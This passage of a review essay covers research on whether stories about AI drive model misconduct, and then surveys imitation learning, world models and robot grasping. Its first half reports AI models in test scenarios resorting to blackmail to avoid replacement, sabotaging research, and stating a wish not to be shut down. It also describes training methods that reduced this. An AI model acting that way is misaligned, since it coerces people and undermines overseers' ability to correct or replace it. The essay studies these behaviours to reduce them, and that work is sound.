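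The study's main comparison doesn't isolate fiction, because the synthetic documents mixed stories with papers and news. A smaller experiment used fiction alone. The team inserted friendly AIs into public-domain novels, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They also generated 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity with an invented label. When prompts addressed the model as an AI, both kinds of fiction improved its choices much less than the targeted documents did. When the prompt addressed the model by the invented label, it made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, which fits the idea that models learn conduct for particular characters. The team suggests that the result was weak because novels are mostly plot and scenery, and because a small model may not carry over good conduct from scenes in a novel to a decision about its own successor.

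OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 good documents, another on as many bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training. On the two-way questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller. On tests that used realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad documents usually had similar results, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tasks that involved using tools, there was no overall difference.

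This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the character account, in which heroes and villains should push a model in opposite directions. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make the subject of AI misconduct more prominent in the model, which helps it learn good conduct later. Or the documents may help it recognise that it is being tested. In the blackmail scene, however, the copy trained on good documents behaved better than the one trained on bad documents, perhaps because the scene is so much like a story.

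### What Anthropic measured

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic considered three explanations for its own blackmail results. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, or the conduct might have spread from training on other skills. There might also have been a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hardly ever showed the model using tools such as email on its own. Anthropic now considers this gap largely responsible.

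A gap explains why nothing stopped the blackmail, but not where the idea came from. Kutasov and colleagues propose that Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and fell back on its pretraining text for what an AI would do next. As evidence, they report an experiment that changed the AI's name in a scene where it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still high under its own name. The conduct evidently depends on which character the model is playing. But the result would look the same whether the model had learned the other characters from science fiction, news reports or stories about people.

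The team then tried to change what the model had learned about AIs. They trained a pretrained model further on fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should think and behave. Training on about 14 million tokens of these stories, which weren't about blackmail, reduced misconduct significantly.

A larger and more varied collection of documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The fall can't be credited to stories alone, because the collection also contained hundreds of millions of tokens of invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. The best evidence that the stories contributed is that adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations,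 with a narrator describing its thoughts.

Fiction helped in Anthropic's experiments but did little in those of Tice and colleagues. Anthropic used more capable models and wrote its stories around the character's reasoning, whereas Tice and colleagues used rewritten novels that were mostly about other things. No experiment has shown which difference matters, and Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure what such stories need to contain.

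### From "most likely" to a headline

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction, but they didn't test this by training a model without science fiction. Their experiments show that adding stories about good AIs reduces blackmail, which could be true even if stories about bad AIs didn't cause the blackmail.

The qualification soon disappeared. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that Anthropic's public statements attributed the behaviour mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation," a phrase that also covers news and technical papers about AI risk. Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), reported that Anthropic thought fictional stories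 online were the cause.

### Reasons and examples

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also tested ways to correct the behaviour. They first generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a temptation much like those in the tests and didn't give in. Training on these reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to act openly and within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The AI in these transcripts usually explained the ethics of its choice instead of just carrying on with its work. Training on the best set of these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

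Both sets of transcripts show the same decision, so the decision can't explain the difference. The added reasons are a plausible explanation, although the extra instruction may have changed the responses in other ways.

In another set of transcripts, the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. In one, an engineer at a power company asks whether to let automated defences act without human approval. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, roughly matching the effect of 85 million tokens of transcripts modelled on the tests. The quality of the advice mattered, because the rate was 19% when the team skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

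A related experiment, described on Anthropic's research blog, trained a model first on documents that explain its intended character and then on examples of good conduct. This worked better than training on the examples alone, whether there were 1,250 examples or 80,000.

Later training can also override the effect of explanations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that requires the AI to share out the work fairly, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When fairness and cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter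 13% of the time, though it still recited and endorsed it about as readily as before.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another version, the later examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The documents raised the model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, so it still broke them nearly half the time. Stories about admirable AIs would probably have a similarly partial effect in situations that no example covers, at least with methods like these. Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may have better unpublished methods.

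### Learning from human characters

*Story Imprinting* shows that stories about people can affect a model's conduct, although most of this research assumes that conduct depends on stories about AIs. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short synthetic stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the adviser reacts to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary chats in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When trained without those 100 stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of chats with rude users.

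Models can also pick up an attitude that no character states. In another experiment, the characters gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hinted through their body language that they liked or disliked the work. The team later offered the model Kimi-K2.6 a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories whose characters seemed to like the work, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories whose characters seemed to dislike it.

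How often the assistant took up a habit depended on the kind of character who had it. The team wrote stories in which helpful people responded to a certain phrase by talking about bees, and dismissive people by talking about crows. They also swapped the animals to make sure that neither was easier to learn. The assistant took up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When the team instructed the model to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

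In preliminary trials, stories about AIs didn't have a significantly greater effect than stories about people. If this holds up, a story about a polite human adviser with a hidden grudge might influence an assistant more than one about an openly murderous computer. *Story Imprinting* also cites a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues that estimated which training documents most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

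These experiments used concentrated sets of artificial stories late in training. In one version, the effect was much weaker when the team mixed the stories with ordinary training text. The experiments show that models can take up conduct from fiction, but not how much today's models have taken up from the films and novels in their training data.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

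The existing tests can't settle the matter. Tests that offer a model two written options measure which one it picks, not whether it would think of the bad action itself and carry it out. The blackmail test does require the model to act, but the scene is so contrived that the model may be continuing a story or responding to an obvious test. It might behave differently in a real office.

A low score in such a scene can also mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in that training.

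A better experiment would vary the fiction and the safety training separately. Researchers would pretrain four versions of a model: one with all the usual text, one without fiction about AI, one without non-fiction about AI, and one without either. They would replace the removed text with other text of the same kind and length. They would then give one copy of each version safety training on chats alone, and another copy safety training on chats along with tasks in which the model uses email and other tools. Every combination would need several runs.

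If science fiction is the source, removing it should reduce blackmail among the models whose safety training covered only chats, and removing non-fiction should do much less. If the models without either kind of text blackmail people just as often, the behaviour must come from elsewhere. It might come from thrillers about human blackmailers, or from ordinary reasoning about means and ends, since in a transcript that Anthropic published, the AI justifies blackmail by the goal it was given and doesn't mention any story. Adding tool use to the safety training might reduce blackmail in all four versions, which would confirm that chat-only training left a gap but wouldn't show where the blackmail came from.

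The test scenes should vary as well. One version would mention the affair only in passing among hundreds of dull emails, to test whether the behaviour depends on a dramatic setting. Another would make the character facing replacement a human employee. If the model continued the story with blackmail whether the character was a human or an AI, its expectations about AIs in particular would be a less likely cause.

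The main obstacle is cost. The models that Tice and colleagues trained were fairly cheap but couldn't work through an inbox, so the experiment would need much larger ones. Researchers can't save money by starting from an existing model, because they can add stories to its training but can't remove the ones it has already learned from.

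## Whether watching can teach cause, effect and physical skill

Films, stories and home videos show what people did and what happened afterwards. A robot needs to predict what will happen if it acts, which can be different because the people in the recordings had reasons for what they did.

### Seeing an action and taking it

Suppose a learner watches 1,000 clips of people carrying china cups across a room. The camera films from the side, so the clips don't show how full the cups are.

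| How the person carries the cup | Clips | Spills | Share that spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both hands | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| In one hand | 800 | 80 | 10% |

One explanation is that holding a cup in both hands makes people walk awkwardly, which causes spills. If so, a robot will spill 30% of the cups it carries with two hands and 10% of those it carries with one.

Another possibility is that the number of hands makes no difference, and people tend to use both hands when a cup is full. If full cups spill 40% of the time and other cups never spill, then 150 full cups among the 200 held with two hands would produce 60 spills, and 200 full cups among the 800 held with one hand would produce 80, as in the table.

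Judea Pearl's notation separates the two cases. Let $x$ be the way of carrying, $y$ a spill and $z$ how full the cup is. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

Under the second explanation, 75% of the cups that people carried in both hands were full, so the learner sees 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of them spill. But a robot that uses both hands however full the cup is will spill only 0.4 × 0.35 = 14% of its cups, if 35% of them are full, as in the footage overall. It would spill the same share with one hand.

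The same table even fits a case where using both hands reduces spills. Suppose all 200 two-handed cups were full and 30% of them spilled, while 200 of the one-handed cups were full and 40% of those spilled.

More clips from the side can't show which explanation is right, because all the explanations predict the same numbers. Clips from above could, since they would show how full each cup was, and so could a small experiment. If the robot carried 100 cups, each in both hands, without checking how full they were, it would spill about 30 under the first explanation and 14 under the second, and chance would rarely hide a difference that large.

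### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. The images it learns from include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on.

This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly. If the driver brakes for two seconds, a camera recording 25 frames a second captures 50 frames of braking. If the light comes on one frame late, it is on in 49 of them. On the road, though, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking. An identical network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well. The recordings include the driver's actions, so missing action data doesn't cause the failure. The light predicts braking,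 but switching it on by hand wouldn't make the driver brake.

The brake light is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in experiments. They added information about the player's previous action to simple control tasks and video games, in some cases as a small number in the corner of the screen. In Pong, the network given this number predicted an expert's moves in new recordings better than the network without it, but played worse. They also include results from another team's driving tests in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, although the number of collisions varied widely.

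A developer who tests such a network only on more recordings of the same expert will therefore choose the worse driver. Trying the networks out in the task reveals the problem directly. The team trained a single network that could act with any combination of its inputs hidden, then tested different combinations in the task and favoured those that scored well. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ combinations, or more than a billion for the 30 numbers that described a Pong screen, so the software estimated how much each input helped instead of testing every combination. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial episodes repaired most of the damage, whereas a standard method that also learns through trials needed about 1,500 on one of them.

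Some remedies need no trials but rely on extra knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with networks that mostly repeat the previous action. Its method works from recordings alone because the researchers already know which information is misleading. *GABRIL* (2025) uses data on where people looked, and it still describes causal confusion as a common problem.

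### Watching other people experiment

Recordings also show people running experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network could learn to experiment by studying such records.

Their simplest test had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them in every episode. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see which others it affected, then used the results to raise a target variable as far as possible. The network learned only by imitating the expert's recorded actions. In all the records, D had no effect on E. The team then let the network act in new systems where E depended mainly on D, and asked it to raise E.

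The network earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than those made by simple rules such as repeating whichever earlier action had produced the highest value. It had never seen D affect E, so it must have found the link through its own trials. In a version with ten variables, it learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had not seen that set of five before.

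Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict words, did something similar in text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and it could change one property of an object and see what happened. Its four worked examples covered only two of the three properties, but it could still solve cases where the third mattered if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

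The method works under these conditions:

- The records show someone intervening, and what happened as a result.
- The learner can intervene when it meets a new system. In a follow-up test, observation alone wasn't enough at that stage.
- For harder tasks, the records include explanations. Without them, networks had more trouble learning to experiment on objects in pictures.

These results answer a common argument that a model trained on recordings can learn only correlations. If a scientist assigns cups to carriers at random and publishes the results, a machine that reads them still has experimental data. But the systems in this study were small and allowed few experiments. The networks also received the expert's actions in the same form they would use for their own, which ordinary video doesn't provide. Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning can be substantially more efficient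 than passive learning.

### Working out the missing actions

One way to use ordinary video is to work out what the person in it did. Genie represents the actions it infers as unlabelled codes. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) instead used a small set of recordings with known actions to infer what players did in videos of Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things.

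1. They paid people to play while software recorded every key press and mouse movement, which gave them 1,962 hours of play.
2. They trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.
3. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web.
4. They trained a policy, a network that chooses actions, to copy the labelled players using only the frames up to the present.

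Inferring an action from its results is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If a block disappears between two frames, the player probably hit it, and inferring this doesn't require knowing why they did. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of recorded actions would have been enough for the labelling.

The policy learned to chop down trees and make simple items, but not reliably. In an hour of play it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, while the paid players made 5.44. The team then trained it further on videos of the early game and let it practise with rewards for progress. It practised for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, which came to some 14 billion frames, or roughly 22 years of play. Afterwards it obtained diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for people with the same goal, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 12% for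 people.

A network that practised without first learning from video earned almost no reward. Even collecting a log takes about 60 consecutive hits on a tree, which random play almost never produces. In this case the network needed both video and practice. A later system by other researchers, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds after 100 million steps of practice without first learning from video.

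Minecraft suits this method because everyone uses the same keyboard and mouse, whereas a robot's gripper needs different commands from a human hand.

### Practising inside a learned model

A policy can also practise inside a world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 does this. The system learned from about 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had collected from paid players. A world model learned to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. A policy learned to copy the players, and another part of the network learned to predict rewards. The policy then practised without the game. It chose an action, the world model generated the result, and the software adjusted the policy according to the predicted reward.

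This works only if the generated result depends on the action. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, it often didn't. When a human player placed a few blocks, Oasis soon added large structures that the player hadn't built. In ordinary recordings, people who place a few blocks often go on to build something, so Oasis may have been continuing a typical video regardless of which keys the player pressed. People could complete 5 of 16 tasks in the larger version of Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4.

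Hafner and colleagues guarded against similar errors. They hid the current task from the part of the network that predicts frames, because otherwise it might have predicted that a player looking for diamonds would find them, whatever the player did. They also trained this part on an even sample of the recordings, because favouring successful play would have made its predictions too optimistic.

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour games of Minecraft and an iron pickaxe in 29%, without practising in the real game. Without such practice, OpenAI's model rarely got beyond wooden sticks. Hafner and colleagues say they used 100 times less data than OpenAI, but they seem to be counting the 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected before filtering. OpenAI kept 70,000 hours, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

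They also tested how many recorded actions the world model needs. They trained models on all the video but only some of the actions, then measured how closely the models' predictions matched real play. On their scale, 0% is the accuracy of a model trained without actions, and 100% is the accuracy of one trained with all of them.

| Hours of video with actions | Agreement in pixel values | Agreement in visual structure |
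|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

In another test, the models received actions only for the game's ordinary landscapes. They still reached 76% and 80% in two regions with different blocks and scenery, which they had seen only in video without actions.

A world model can therefore learn most of what it needs for prediction from watching, and can learn how the controls work from a few percent of the actions. But the policy that found diamonds had the actions for all 2,541 hours, along with records of when players obtained each item, so the experiment doesn't show how often a policy with only 100 hours of actions would succeed.

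### From video to a robot arm

Assran and colleagues tried a similar approach on real robots with V-JEPA 2. They froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of footage of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The footage included both failed and successful attempts. For each frame, the predictor received the encoder's features, seven numbers describing the gripper's position, angle and opening, and the change in those numbers before the next frame. It then had to predict the next frame's features.

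To carry out a task, the robot receives a picture of the result that someone wants. It then searches for the actions $a_{1:T}$ with the lowest value of

$$\lVert P(a_{1:T}; s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $s_k$ is the gripper's present state, $z_k$ is the present picture's features, $z_g$ is the goal picture's features, and $P$ is the predicted outcome. The software tries random sequences of actions, draws new ones close to the best, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action, takes another picture and plans again.

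The team ran the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training footage. It moved the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target, and could also pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere. But for that task someone had to provide pictures of two intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, so the robot didn't have to work out the order of the steps.

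The success alone doesn't show how much V-JEPA 2's million hours of video contributed, but grasping improved with V-JEPA 2.1, which is some evidence that the encoder matters.

Developers can also start with a network that has learned from people's recordings and train it directly as a robot's policy. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading robot policies build on vision-language models trained on web data. Alternatively, developers can have a video generator produce a demonstration and use software to convert its movements into ones the robot can make. This could save a lot of money because human demonstrations are expensive to collect. But objects in generated video sometimes vanish or change shape, and a robot that copies such a clip may learn a movement that can't work.

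The type of pretraining probably matters. In the Minecraft experiments, a policy built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Policies built on Dreamer 4's world model did better, even before any practice inside that model's simulation. But the world model had trained on Minecraft videos, so the comparison doesn't show that learning from video is generally better than learning from captioned pictures.

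Large systems still use a lot of action data. NVIDIA used about a thousand times as much for Cosmos 3 as V-JEPA 2's robot predictor needed, although Cosmos 3 also has to cover people, vehicles and cameras.

### Unfamiliar interactions

A robot will sometimes push or pour things that behave differently from anything in its training data. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models that receive actions handle such differences. They trained a separate video model for each of eight simulated tasks, then changed something about the task. The table gives the average squared error on the moving parts of the picture, multiplied by 1,000.

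| Task | What changed | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing cubes | Positions or number of cubes | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| Pouring water | Amount of water | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Stacking cubes | Direction of the target | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Pushing cloth over a ball | Size of the cloth | 63.7 | 93.7 |
| Moving a two-joint arm | Area to reach | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Pushing sand | Amount and layout of the sand | 6.2 | 15.5 |
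| Moving a seven-joint arm | Wider range of movement | 13.5 | 53.8 |
| Pushing a rope | Longer rope | 2.6 | 12.9 |

Results for pushing cubes remained good, although cubes occasionally vanished from the video. The error for the seven-joint arm rose fourfold. When the amount of water was unfamiliar, the robot in the video usually poured correctly, but some water could disappear.

Xue and colleagues emphasise the arm and the cloth, where the error rose most in absolute terms. The rope's error rose most in relative terms, almost fivefold, though the maximum rope length increased only from 2.8 metres in training to 3.1 in testing. The team concludes that the models still rely heavily on appearance. Comparisons between tasks are rough, because nobody can say whether a slightly longer rope is as big a change as a new area for an arm to reach.

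More interaction data helped where situations varied a lot. When the team cut the training set for pushing cubes from 1,987 recordings to 497, the error over the whole picture doubled on unfamiliar versions of the task. The same proportional cut for pouring water raised the error by only about a third, probably because pours vary little. A model four times as large also reduced the seven-joint arm's error on unfamiliar movements by about a third.

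None of these models had been pretrained on ordinary video, apart from the network that compressed their frames. In the earlier experiment with swinging lamps, pretrained generators kept track of objects better than models trained from scratch, so pretraining might help here too. Real sensors and materials could also cause problems that the simulations leave out.

### Weight, friction and grip

Some of the information a robot needs isn't in the picture at all. Suppose a gripper holds a cup between two fingers, each pressing with force $N$. Friction on each side can support at most $\mu N$, where $\mu$ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. To hold a cup of mass $m$ without letting it slip, the gripper needs

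$$N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose an empty cup has a mass of 0.3 kilograms and a full one 0.6, and that $\mu$ is 0.6 when the cup is dry and 0.2 when it is wet.

| Cup | Force needed from each finger |
|---|---|
| Empty and dry | 2.5 newtons |
| Full and dry | 4.9 newtons |
| Empty and wet | 7.4 newtons |
| Full and wet | 14.7 newtons |

All four cups can look the same from the side, but the last needs six times as much force as the first. Always gripping with 15 newtons would work for sturdy china but might crush a paper cup, so a robot would do better to adjust its grip by touch.

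Video contains some clues to physical properties, since people lift heavy things more slowly and wet surfaces shine. But in the Physion++ test, even GPT-5.5 was only slightly better than chance at using clues from an object's movement. Language doesn't easily supply the missing information either. Mei and colleagues point out that it is hard to describe in words exactly how a gripper touches a piece of cloth.

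In the TouchSight experiment, adding pressure-glove recordings roughly doubled the correlation between a network's force estimates and the true forces. Fifty hours of recordings gave 85% of the improvement that 500 hours did. The experiment measured how well the network estimated force, but a robot that relied on such estimates might still drop cups.

V-JEPA 2's robot predictor had measurements only of the gripper's position, angle and opening, not of force. A robot using it could still pick up objects, so touch sensing isn't necessary for every grasp. Robots need it most when the acceptable range of force is narrow and the image doesn't show where that range lies.

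### How much interaction is left

These experiments give rough amounts for the interaction that a system still needs after watching.

| What the system has to learn | Interaction in the experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs to ignore when copying an expert | Tens of trial episodes | Most of the damage repaired on two simple tasks |
| What a gripper's movements do | Under 62 hours of other people's robot control | Picking up and placing objects in two new laboratories |
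| What a game's controls do | 100 hours of recorded play | 85% or more of the benefit of having every action |
| How to estimate a hand's force from video | 50 hours of glove recordings | 85% of the benefit of 500 hours |
| How to make a diamond pickaxe | About 22 years of simulated practice | Success in 2.5% of ten-minute games |

Learning what the controls do seems to take fairly little data. In the robot and Minecraft experiments, a few dozen to a hundred hours of suitable recordings taught the learner much of this without it having to act itself. Learning a long and difficult skill took far more data, because a small error early on can ruin everything that follows. Dreamer 4 shows that a good world model can replace real practice, but its success rate at obtaining diamonds was only 0.7%.

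An amount of practice that is practical in a game could be impractical on a robot. A thousand robots running nonstop would need about eight days to match OpenAI's 22 years of practice, not counting repairs or the time to reset everything after each attempt. How much interaction physical skills require therefore depends largely on how much of the practice can be done in a world model. The results on rope, cloth and jointed arms suggest that the model's predictions will be least reliable for some of the interactions a robot most needs to practise.
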